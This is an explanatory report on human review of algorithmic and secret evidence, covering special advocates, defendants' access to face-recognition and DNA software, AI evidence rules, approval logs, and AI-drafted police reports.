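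Access can have more than two levels. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) had to decide whether the government must say publicly if it had given Apple a "technical capability notice", an order under surveillance law. Everyone attended the open part of the hearing. Apple stayed for a private part, but the campaign groups that had brought a related claim did not. Apple then left before the closed part. At each stage, the tribunal's own lawyer argued for anyone excluded.

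### The right to a gist

The European Court of Human Rights prompted Britain's special advocate system with its judgment in *Chahal v UK* (1996). The government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security, and had detained him for six years. An advisory panel reviewed the secret evidence, but Chahal had no lawyer at the panel, received only an outline of the case against him and never learned what the panel advised. The Court found this inadequate, and noted that in Canada a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses in the person's absence. In 1997 Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court for such appeals, and provided for special advocates.

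After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government detained foreign terrorist suspects whom it could not deport, and the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) heard their appeals. Some detainees didn't trust advocates appointed by the legal advisers of the ministers who had detained them, and refused to take part.

In *A v UK* (2009), the European Court considered the cases of 11 of these detainees. It held that an advocate could not usefully help someone who knew too little about the allegations to give effective instructions. An allegation that a man had attended a named training camp between stated dates would be specific enough, because he could show that he had been elsewhere. Two of the men knew that the government suspected them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence about the money, but the government had kept secret whatever linked the money to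 terrorism. The Court found that the procedure had been unfair to them and to two others.

Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this ruling to control orders, which placed suspects under curfews and other restrictions. A person under an order must receive enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions, though the government need not reveal its sources or the details of its evidence. The duty applies even if disclosure would damage national security, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Schedule 7 Stop and Search* (2026) explains. The government then had to choose between disclosing more and giving up the order, and in AF's case it gave up the order.

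In the earlier workshop example, a gist might read, "You let a militant group store rockets in your workshop in early May," and would not mention the flour driver. The owner could reply that he had rented the building to someone else in April.

In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't adopt closed procedures in ordinary civil claims such as al-Libi's without Parliament's authority. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gave them that authority. The Act does not guarantee a gist, and recent rulings have kept the duty in *AF (No 3)* narrow. In March 2026, Chamberlain refused this level of disclosure to Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who acts for Hamas and whose phone police had seized at a port. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) reports that the judge also rejected any intermediate level of disclosure. If *AF (No 3)* doesn't apply, the court must not disclose anything that would damage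 national security.

### Canada and the United States

Canada borrowed the idea of special advocates back from Britain. Under its security certificates, the government could detain and deport a non-citizen after one judge had reviewed the secret evidence, with nobody present to challenge it. In *Charkaoui* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court held that this violated the Charter of Rights, and cited British special advocates as a less intrusive alternative. Parliament created its own special advocates in 2008. The following year, a judge ordered the government to disclose more of its case against Adil Charkaoui. The government withdrew the evidence instead, and the judge quashed the certificate.

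In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new system. The Court required the government to keep the person reasonably informed throughout the case, and to withdraw evidence if it could not give the minimum disclosure. But the Court refused to let the special advocates question the intelligence service's informants. In 2009 the trial court learned that the service had not disclosed lie-detector results that cast doubt on an informant in Mohamed Harkat's case. An advocate who could read only the service's account, without questioning the informant, would have had little chance of discovering this.

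The United States uses a weaker model in its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an independent adviser when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it decides that doing so is not appropriate. These advisers can argue for privacy and civil liberties, but they do not represent the target. No adviser takes part in most applications, because they depend on facts rather than on new or significant legal questions.

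The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including a failure to tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency. A lawyer with access to the files and a duty to argue against the applications might have found some of these, but one who only advised on how to interpret the statute would not have.

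The U.S. Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists on secret evidence, but the court did not hear its first case until July 2026. *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (Vladeck, 2026) explains that lawyers with security clearances can see the classified evidence on the accused person's behalf, but only in some of the court's cases.

### How well the British system works

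Closed procedures are fairly rare and slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 applications under the 2013 Act in the year to June 2025, 11 of them from disputes about the relocation of Afghans to Britain. Judges made 16 declarations permitting the use of closed material, some in response to older applications, and nobody asked them to revoke any. Nine of the 13 new applications led to a declaration within the year. These declarations took between four days and 11 months to get, with a median of 72 days, but cases can take much longer to reach judgment. One Northern Irish claim over wrongful arrests took more than nine years from application to judgment.

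The report does not show how often an advocate got material disclosed or changed the result of a case. The best evidence that advocates help comes from individual cases. Farbey records that advocates for the families of Afghans killed in British military operations reached an agreement to have some of the secret material summarised in open gists. In December 2025, Chamberlain ruled in favour of al-Libi's advocate, Rachel Toney, on how widely the government had to search for relevant documents.

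Special advocates have been among the system's strongest critics. Chamberlain had been one, and in 2012, before he became a judge, he compared closed procedures with the trial in Kafka's novel. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers draws on the views of another advocate, Angus McCullough, who distinguishes the unfairness built into closed hearings from the avoidable unfairness caused by poor support for advocates.

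Parliament had required a review of the first five years, to June 2018. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who had chaired SIAC, began it in 2021, and the government published his report in November 2022. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they complained of inadequate support and the government's failure to respond to the report. The government responded at the end of May, 18 months after publishing the report and just before a general election. McCullough's *Washed-up* (2024) called the response underwhelming.

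The Ministry of Justice's latest report now includes a table of individual cases, as Ouseley recommended, and says there are enough vetted court staff to meet demand. Advocates have also since taken new cases. Al-Libi chose his advocate around the time of the government's response, so their refusal was probably short or did not involve all of them.

In January 2026, the government damaged confidence in the system again. Toney had represented another Guantánamo detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in a similar claim that the government settled in 2025. She used the secret files from that case to argue about which documents al-Libi should get. She had twice asked for officials to collect files from the old case, but nobody had. When lawyers for the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, learned she was using the secret files, they pressed to get them back and discussed reporting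 her to her professional regulator.

On 20 January, a government security officer emailed Toney that he was coming to collect the files. Less than an hour later, government staff were searching the safe in her office while she was out. One of them was on the legal team representing the intelligence services against al-Libi. They took her files and notes and deleted a folder from her secure computer.

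Chamberlain found that the entry was lawful, that the intelligence service had not acted for an improper purpose, and that no opposing lawyer had read the notes. He had the papers returned so that she could prepare for the next hearing. He found no basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. He criticised the office that supports special advocates for failing to resist. The office is part of the government's legal department but is supposed to work independently. The head of the department apologised for a "collective failure". In June the department was still preparing new rules on collecting advocates' papers, and Chamberlain postponed any decision on further action until he had seen them.

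### What would carry over to approving force

Unlike most reviewers of a target file, a special advocate has access to the secret material, a duty to argue against the government, and independence from the people who want the decision. All three would help anyone who approves strikes.

The gist is harder to transfer, because a government can't tell a man that it plans to bomb his house and ask for his response. An advocate could therefore look only for contrary evidence that already exists in government files or public sources. That might have been enough at Minab, where the analyst's note and the school's website both existed. It probably would not have been enough in Kabul, because Zemari Ahmadi was the person best able to explain the containers.

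Closed hearings also usually concern deportation, restrictions on movement, money or access to documents. A court can lift a curfew or award compensation if it later discovers a mistake. British closed hearings about killings have taken place long after the deaths. The inquiry in Farbey's case concerns operations between 2010 and 2013, and she was still ruling on access to evidence in August 2026. In 2013, American politicians discussed a special court for drone strikes, but Congress did not create one.

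### A version for planned strikes

For planned strikes, a special advocate would work best while staff are preparing the target list, before anyone has set a time for the attack. If a system recommended striking a building it identified as a naval headquarters, an advocate from a separate office would receive the recommendation and everything the staff had used to support it. Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* reports a similar rule in immigration cases, where advocates must receive the material that the author of an assessment relied on. Because the staff may have missed something, the advocate would also need authority to search databases and tools they had not used, and to order a new satellite image.

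The advocate would then write down each objection, or list the searches that had found nothing. The staff would have to answer in writing, and the commander would hear both sides if they still disagreed. An unresolved objection about whether a building was civilian would go to a more senior commander. If an intelligence service refused to let the advocate see decisive evidence, the commander could not rely on that evidence. This adapts the choice the government faced after *AF (No 3)*, but the advocate would receive the information instead of the target. On the day of the strike, the advocate would check only for changes, such as children in a new image.

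Advocates who review targets should have general permission to apply what they learn in one file to another. Chamberlain held that special advocates need permission to reuse secret documents in a different case, which makes sense in litigation. But an advocate who had read 50 target files might notice that five depended on the same informant, or that records from a particular year were often out of date.

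### A version for arrests

For a warrant based on a face match, a duty lawyer could receive the draft affidavit and the full search results before the judge does. Most of this material isn't secret, so the lawyer would rarely need a security clearance. The suspect is excluded, usually because he might run away or destroy evidence.

In Robert Dillon's case, more than seven months passed between the match and the application for a warrant, so a few hours for a lawyer's review would not have caused a significant delay. The lawyer could have told the judge about the evidence the application left out. Dillon already knew that police suspected him, so the lawyer could also have asked him where he was that night. In other cases, police could give the suspect a gist soon after the arrest, including the place, date and time of the alleged crime, which would often be enough for an innocent person to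 find an alibi.

### The main objections

There aren't enough advocates for a large campaign. If each review took two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets in one day, about as many as American forces struck on the first day in Iran, would take about 170 advocates working 12-hour shifts. Spread over 60 days, the same work would take about four advocates working a little over eight hours a day. So the system could work for buildings on a list prepared over months, but hardly ever for a moving vehicle, and it would not have helped the Patriot crews.

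The law of war gives an enemy soldier no right to a hearing, but the advocate would be testing whether the target was a military one at all. Commanders must already do everything feasible to verify this before an attack, and a two-hour review is feasible for a fixed building.

An advocate's independence would be harder to protect inside an army than in a court. Even in London, under judicial oversight, the opposing side's staff searched an advocate's safe. A military advocate whose promotion depended on the commander would have a reason to keep objections mild. A separate office should appoint advocates, store their notes and manage their careers.

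The people in the building wouldn't know they had an advocate, so nobody would complain about a poor one. The office could test advocates by adding old files with known errors to their work. An advocate who caught 12 of 20 planted errors would probably miss about 40% of similar errors in real files, and commanders should know that figure.

The advocate's presence could also make commanders less careful. Chamberlain warns that having a special advocate doesn't by itself make a closed procedure fair, and a commander who sees "advocate consulted" on a file might approve it more readily. Any file the advocate had no time to read should be marked as unread by the advocate at the top.

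## Defendants' access to the algorithm and its results

Special advocates test evidence for people who cannot see it, but defendants in ordinary American criminal cases can test it through their own lawyers and experts. They get the evidence through discovery, in which each side discloses material before trial. This is often the first time anyone outside the investigation examines the software's output.

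Discovery comes too late to help the judge who signed the warrant, but it can affect later cases. A detective who expects a defence lawyer to read the whole candidate list has a reason to read it first and to record why he picked one face.

That incentive is weak if hardly any cases get that far. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas produce 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. If a detective hides weak matches in 20 cases and defence experts examine a random 5% of all cases, the chance that they examine at least one of the 20 is 64%. If they examine only 1% of cases, the chance is 18%. The real chance may be lower, because prosecutors often drop weak cases or offer generous deals in them.

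### What a defendant can ask for

Defence lawyers may ask for several things, which differ in how much they reveal and how hard the other side resists:

- **Whether police used the software at all.** Without this, a lawyer doesn't know to ask for anything else.
- **The probe image, any edited copies and the full candidate list.** These can show a poor image or a more plausible suspect.
- **Error rates.** The defence needs them to interpret a score.
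- **The source code.** These are the instructions that programmers wrote, and they may contain mistakes.
- **Permission to test the software.** An expert could run new images through it and count the errors.

Police usually hold the search results, so they can easily disclose them. The source code normally belongs to a company that wants to keep it from competitors.

### The duty to disclose favourable evidence

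In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it is material to guilt or punishment, even if they withheld it in good faith. Later rulings extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence known only to the police. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

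*Lynch v. State* (2018) shows how hard it can be to meet that test. In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 of crack cocaine from a man, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the picture through the state's face recognition system, which returned several possible matches. The system gave Willie Allen Lynch one star as a measure of confidence, and the analyst didn't know how many stars were possible. Lynch, who said police had the wrong man, never received the photographs of the other possible matches. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison.

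Lynch argued on appeal that prosecutors had violated *Brady*. The court disagreed because he couldn't show that the other people on the list looked like the seller, but he needed their photographs to show that. The appeal judges could have ordered prosecutors to produce the photographs and examined them. The court had some reason to think they would not have mattered, since the officers had met the seller face to face and identified Lynch, and the jurors had compared the phone pictures with him.

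*Brady* requires prosecutors to disclose even less to defendants who plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a plea agreement, prosecutors need not disclose evidence that merely undermines their witnesses. Lower courts disagree about whether they must disclose evidence of innocence at that stage. A candidate list could be either kind of evidence, because it undermines a witness who picked the defendant from a line-up and may also contain the culprit.

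### Source code and risk scores

In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), California prosecutors accused Martell Chubbs of a 1977 murder. They relied on TrueAllele, Cybergenetics's program for calculating how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the source code and excluded the results when the company refused. An appeal court reversed his decision, holding that the code was a trade secret and that Chubbs hadn't shown he needed it. Chubbs could still study the program's published method and validation tests, and cross-examine the prosecution's expert.

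In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. The sentencing judge saw scores from a program called COMPAS that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighted the factors. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information the program used, which came from his criminal record and his own answers, and that the scores hadn't determined the sentence.

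A defendant who checked the inputs could find a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a factor that the program weighted too heavily. The court tried to compensate by requiring written warnings to judges, including that the method was secret and that some studies had found that it disproportionately classified minority offenders as high risk. These warnings give judges a reason for caution, but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

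A New Jersey appeal court was more sympathetic to the defence in *State v. Pickett* (2021), another murder case that relied on TrueAllele. It ordered disclosure of the source code under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge whether the software was reliable enough to use in court. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, sets out the test from that ruling. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it, and the judge considers four things:

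1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including any support from expert testimony;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court could protect the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else relevant in the particular case.

### Face searches in New Jersey

Two years later, the same appeal court applied that test to facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga*. After an armed robbery at a phone shop, New Jersey detectives relied on a search by New York police that matched Francisco Arteaga's mugshot to grainy surveillance footage. Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). His lawyers asked for 13 items, from the software's name to its source code, but the trial judge refused the request.

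Mawla (2023), writing for the appeal court, reversed that decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Suspect Nabbed by Facial Recognition Wins Right to Inspect Tech*, the court found that withholding the details denied Arteaga possible evidence against two eyewitness identifications. His lawyers had also supplied a detailed declaration from an expert, who argued that nobody could judge the match without knowing how the software had learned to compare faces and how well it performed on images like this one.

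Arteaga eventually took a plea deal after years in jail awaiting trial, so no jury ever heard what an expert made of the search.

In *State v. Miles*, New Jersey's Supreme Court had a chance to consider the same 13 items. In June 2021 someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City. An informant who hadn't seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". Police took a photograph from that man's Instagram profile and ran a search with it. Their report described a "positive match" to Tybear Miles. Relatives and acquaintances later identified him in other footage, but none identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting.

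The prosecution had handed over four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Miles was eighth on one list of 10 candidates, while five different photographs of him filled the top five places on the other. The difference could come from edits to the image, another database or another version of the software. His lawyers couldn't tell which, because they didn't know what software police had used. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any search.

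Prosecutors argued that the search was only an investigative tool, which they didn't intend to use at trial. On 24 June 2026 the court unanimously held that Miles was still entitled to know which tools police had used and how. Fasciale reasoned that the information could help Miles to challenge the people who identified him, to criticise the investigation, and to argue that someone else on the lists was the killer. He added that such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. The state's Attorney General opposed wider disclosure but accepted that police should disclose the image they searched and the matches they found.

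The Supreme Court reversed the order to disclose the source code, at least for now. The trial judge had treated *Arteaga* as a fixed checklist, and the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) had agreed that the ruling applied because prosecutors didn't dispute using the technology. The Supreme Court held that each defendant must show a need for proprietary information. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know whether the code would help.

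*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts, but it gives police there a reason to keep good records, because a detective can no longer assume that a search will stay undisclosed if it only produced a lead. Enforcement is less certain, since the trial judge chooses the remedy if prosecutors can't supply the information. Excluding the search results would achieve little, because prosecutors don't plan to use them. An effective penalty might have to cover the identifications that followed the search, as the suppression order in Tolbert's case covered the pistol and tracksuit before an appeal court reversed it.

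### Whether trade secrets deserve special protection

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Judges can already refuse requests that are irrelevant or too broad, and can restrict how defence lawyers use the material they receive. In her view, a privilege mainly keeps out evidence that a judge would otherwise have found relevant and safe to disclose.

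Wexler also argues that trade-secret law exists to stop rivals from exploiting a company's work, and that criminal defendants are rarely rivals. She sees no reason to give software companies more protection than others who must hand over sensitive information, such as a witness's private messages.

Developers reply that even if a defendant is no threat to their business, his expert may work for a competitor, and that no court can undo a leak. They also argue that reading the source code is a poor way to check a program. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, said TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code and estimated that reading it at 10 lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Developers say an expert learns more by testing the program on samples whose true answers are known.

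Perlin's estimate assumes that one person reads every line, but an expert would probably start with the parts most likely to matter. Testing can also miss errors that occur only in unusual cases. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in another DNA program, STRmix, had affected results in 60 criminal cases. The developers considered the effect minor, which may be right, but a defendant could not have checked this without access to the code.

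### Protective orders and testing

Judges can resolve much of this dispute with a protective order, which lets the defence see secret material under conditions. A judge might name the experts who may read the code, confine them to one computer without internet access, and ban them from using what they learn outside the case. A breach can lead to a fine or imprisonment for contempt. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics had offered inspection on its own terms, including a $1 million penalty for a leak, which could deter an honest expert. A judge can set terms that protect the company without deterring experts.

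Such an order interferes with a defence much less than a closed hearing does. The defendant may not see the code, but he still knows the allegations and can discuss them freely with his lawyer.

The main drawback of a protective order is that it can keep an expert's findings from other defendants. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered disclosure of the code for the city's own DNA program. A defence expert found that the program discarded some data without notifying users, although the city's laboratory maintained that this didn't affect the program's reliability. A protective order kept the details from other defendants until the judge lifted it in 2017, at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Such orders could avoid this problem by letting experts report errors to a regulator or to other courts.

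For facial recognition, permission to test the software would probably help a defendant more than access to its code. Modern programs learn to compare faces from millions of photographs, so much of what determines a score is in learned numbers rather than in instructions an expert can read. Arteaga's 13 items did not include a right to run the software.

Suppose an expert takes photographs of 200 people who aren't in the gallery, degrades them to the quality of the probe image and searches for each one. In 30 searches (15%), the top result is a stranger with a score at least as high as the defendant's. A similar test on people who are in the gallery returns the right person at that score or higher 60% of the time. If there was a 50% chance that the culprit was in the gallery, the match gives roughly an 80% chance that the defendant is the culprit (60 ÷ (60 + 15)). If the expert had instead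 used a 0.1% false match rate from tests on good photographs, the same calculation would have given 99.8%.

### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to show that their methods are reliable. A party might avoid that requirement by presenting a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works.

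A proposed new rule, Rule 707, would close this gap. The party offering a system's output would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The latest draft would also require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain the system. An explanatory note suggests asking whether testers had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opposing party had received enough information about how it works.

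The rule is a long way from taking effect. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the 59 written comments, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence but decided not to publish the new draft.

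By then the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the specialists the committee consulted on 15 October struggled to separate AI output from "ordinary uses of software". On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

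Even if the committee adopts the rule, it would not cover most of the cases described here. It would govern output that a party offers at a federal trial, and Miles's prosecutors were in a state court and never planned to offer theirs. Where an expert testifies, as in the TrueAllele cases, the existing rules on expert evidence already apply. The federal evidence rules also don't apply when a judge issues a warrant or sentences someone, so a detective could still use an untested match to obtain an arrest warrant, and a judge could still consider a secret risk score when setting a prison term.

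## Records of what the approver saw

The New Jersey State Police had no record of any search in Tybear Miles's case. Even when a record exists, it may contain only the approver's name, the time and the word "approved". Such an entry doesn't show how long the approver spent checking, or whether they had any evidence that would have justified refusing.

Investigators of the Vincennes shooting had more evidence, because they could use the ship's tapes to compare the crew's reports with the airliner's actual altitude.

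### What an approval log should contain

The table shows an invented log entry for a commander who approved a strike on a building.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved by Commander Hale, 12 June, 14:02:48 | Who approved the strike, and when? |
| Recommendation | Building 417, vehicle depot, 91% confidence | What did the software propose? |
| Software | Version 6.2, installed 3 June | Could an update explain the error? |
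| Inputs | Satellite image of 2 June; database record last changed in 2021 | How old was the information? |
| Display | Saved copy of the screen: label, image, summary, two earlier approvals | What did the commander see without clicking on anything? |
| Held but not shown | Image of 11 June; analyst's comment that the trucks may carry food aid | What contrary evidence did the system hold? |
| Databases searched | Three of five | Where else might contrary evidence have been? |
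| Opened | Satellite image, for 14 seconds | What did the commander check? |
| Time and workload | File open for 38 seconds; 46 more due by 16:00 | Was there time to check more? |

The commander would not have found the comment about food aid even after 20 minutes with the material on the screen, but could have asked why the database record was five years old. If the log had no "held but not shown" field, investigators might conclude that the commander had simply been careless.

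The log has to store copies of the evidence, because a link to a database record would lead investigators to the current version, which staff may have corrected after the strike.

Contrary evidence is the hardest field to fill. Software could search for the building's location in every connected database at the moment of approval, but it would miss notes in unconnected tools, such as the analyst's note about the Minab school. If the record lists the databases searched, investigators at least know where else to look.

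A log for a face search would need to include the probe image and any edits made to it, the gallery, the full candidate list and the photographs the analyst enlarged.

### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the text of the main provision, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must include those relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

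- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

In Robert Dillon's case, these records would have shown which image the sheriff's office searched and against which database. They did not have to include his score, the other candidates, the software version or how long anyone spent on the comparison.

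The wording also leaves a gap for repeated searches. Suppose an analyst searches with three blurred stills and finds no match, then tries a fourth, which matches a stranger. The log must keep the fourth still but need not keep the other three. A defence expert could tell from the logged times that the analyst ran four searches, but could not see the three stills that found no match.

The last item refers to the Act's two-person check. National law can exempt the police from this check, and it is unclear whom the log must name in that case.

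In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests a longer list that includes the model's version and settings, the source of the inputs, and the outputs. Its example log, for a face recognition system used to clock in at work, also includes the confidence of each identification. Neither list includes a specific field for what the verifiers opened.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require both the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. In Dillon's case, a log kept for only six months could have been deleted about six weeks before the detective applied for a warrant.

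A defence lawyer could argue that the appropriate period for police to keep logs is at least as long as the case. But keeping every log for years would also mean keeping the faces of people whom the software matched by mistake. Police could keep the logs of searches that led to an arrest until any trial or compensation claim ends, and delete the rest sooner.

Like the Act's oversight duties, these rules don't apply to biometric identification until December 2027.

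### Traceability in the US military

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is that its systems should be traceable, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This mainly concerns how engineers build a system, not what a commander saw when making a particular decision.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software turn such goals into practical steps. They took an invented AI program and an invented conventional one through the planning phase and checked at each point whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. Cybersecurity was well covered, but the main guidance on tracing a model's behaviour and deciding when to retrain it was weak or absent. Rules on the origins of data and human oversight were scattered across supplementary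 documents, so each program office had to interpret them itself.

A program office can still demand detailed logs from a contractor. Lugo and Davis studied the rules rather than a real system, so Maven may keep better records than the rules require.

### Police reports written with AI

American states have begun to regulate the use of AI in police reports, a different kind of record, on which prosecutors and judges rely. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts a report from the transcript of a camera's audio. The officer then edits the draft and signs a statement that he or she has reviewed it.

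The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, found in July 2025 that Axon's report-writing program saved no drafts, so nobody could tell afterwards which sentences an officer had written. An Axon manager had explained that the company didn't want to create more "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with the program. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, adds a disclosure to each such report, so it could search for that wording and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

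The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to name the program and include the officer's signature confirming that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it processed. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has checked the report, but it doesn't require agencies to keep drafts or logs.

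Neither law would fill the gaps in Miles's case. California's law covers only programs that draft reports from recordings or dictation, so a detective who leaves a face search out of the file doesn't break it. Utah's law covers any police record written with generative AI, but not the searches behind it.

Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off by default and doesn't save the officer's later edits. By default, the program doesn't draft reports about felonies or arrests, and its log shows whether an officer then changed the type of incident to get a draft.

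The guide also says that new user roles can't view video by default, although they can read transcripts and generate drafts. If an agency doesn't change this setting, its staff could draft reports about footage they aren't allowed to watch.

### The ChatGPT footnote

Such logs don't help when officers use other software. In *Opinion and Order*, a federal ruling from November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis considered immigration agents' use of force during a crackdown in the Chicago area. A footnote describes body-camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asking it to write the narrative for a report.

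The judge's conclusion, as quoted by Gizmodo, was conditional. "To the extent that agents use ChatGPT" for these reports, she wrote, it further undermines their credibility and may explain why the reports were inaccurate when compared with the footage. Gizmodo also reports that the agent submitted ChatGPT's text as his report, but the Associated Press account in The Independent, *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns*, doesn't mention this. One video isn't enough to establish how common the practice was.

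American courts judge a use of force largely from the perspective of the officer involved. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told the Associated Press that giving a program one sentence and a few pictures amounts to "begging it to make up facts". The judge could identify the problem only because a camera was recording while the agent typed. Keeping the agent's sentence and images with the finished text would have let her separate what he reported from what ChatGPT added.

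### When the approver takes the blame

Better logs could also be unfair to approvers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

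One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage blamed human error.

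Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she also blames the design of the control room and managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A log of the operators' actions alone would have shown that they shut off the pumps, and adding the readings in front of them would have explained why. Likewise, the display and workload fields in the invented approval shift some of the attention to the staff who prepared the file and set the deadline. They don't excuse the commander entirely, because the deadline left about two and a half minutes for each remaining file and the commander spent 38 seconds on this one.

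### Going through the motions

Approvers who know that their superiors check viewing times may leave files open while they do something else. Axon's optional safeguards have a similar weakness. A police agency can require officers to change at least 10% of the words in a draft, but moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft could apparently comply by moving 40 words to another paragraph.

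Draft One can also insert obvious errors that officers must delete before they submit a report. One of Axon's examples is a spy network run by "a group of highly trained squirrels". Deleting such an error shows that an officer skimmed the text, but not that he or she would have noticed a subtler one, such as a wrong street name.

A Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required police to publish whether they use such settings. The state Senate passed it 28–0, but the House returned it in March without passing it, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

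Viewing times are probably more useful for finding patterns than for setting minimums. If one approver opened no documents in 300 files while colleagues opened two or three in each, a supervisor would have good reason to ask why. Before blaming the approver, the supervisor should check whether the displays included any documents to open.

### Who should keep the logs

Logs may embarrass the people who control them. For example, a police administrator can leave storage of original drafts switched off in Draft One, Axon's report-writing software. Axon also keeps records. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-written reports for a journalist, Axon helped by exporting the list. But a company has little reason to volunteer logs that show its product failing.

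An inspector general, court or regulator could hold a copy of the log. If the log contained secret target files, the outside body wouldn't need to see them. When a commander approved a strike, the system would run the log entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and send only the string to the outside body. Changing one word of the entry later would produce a different string, and if the entries were numbered, a gap would reveal a missing one.

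This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start, or an approval that someone gave by phone and never entered. It also can't recover a deleted entry, so the outside body would need the full file, if its staff had the necessary clearance.

### Replaying past approvals

Complete logs would let auditors replay old decisions with new reviewers. This would also reach errors nobody has complained about.

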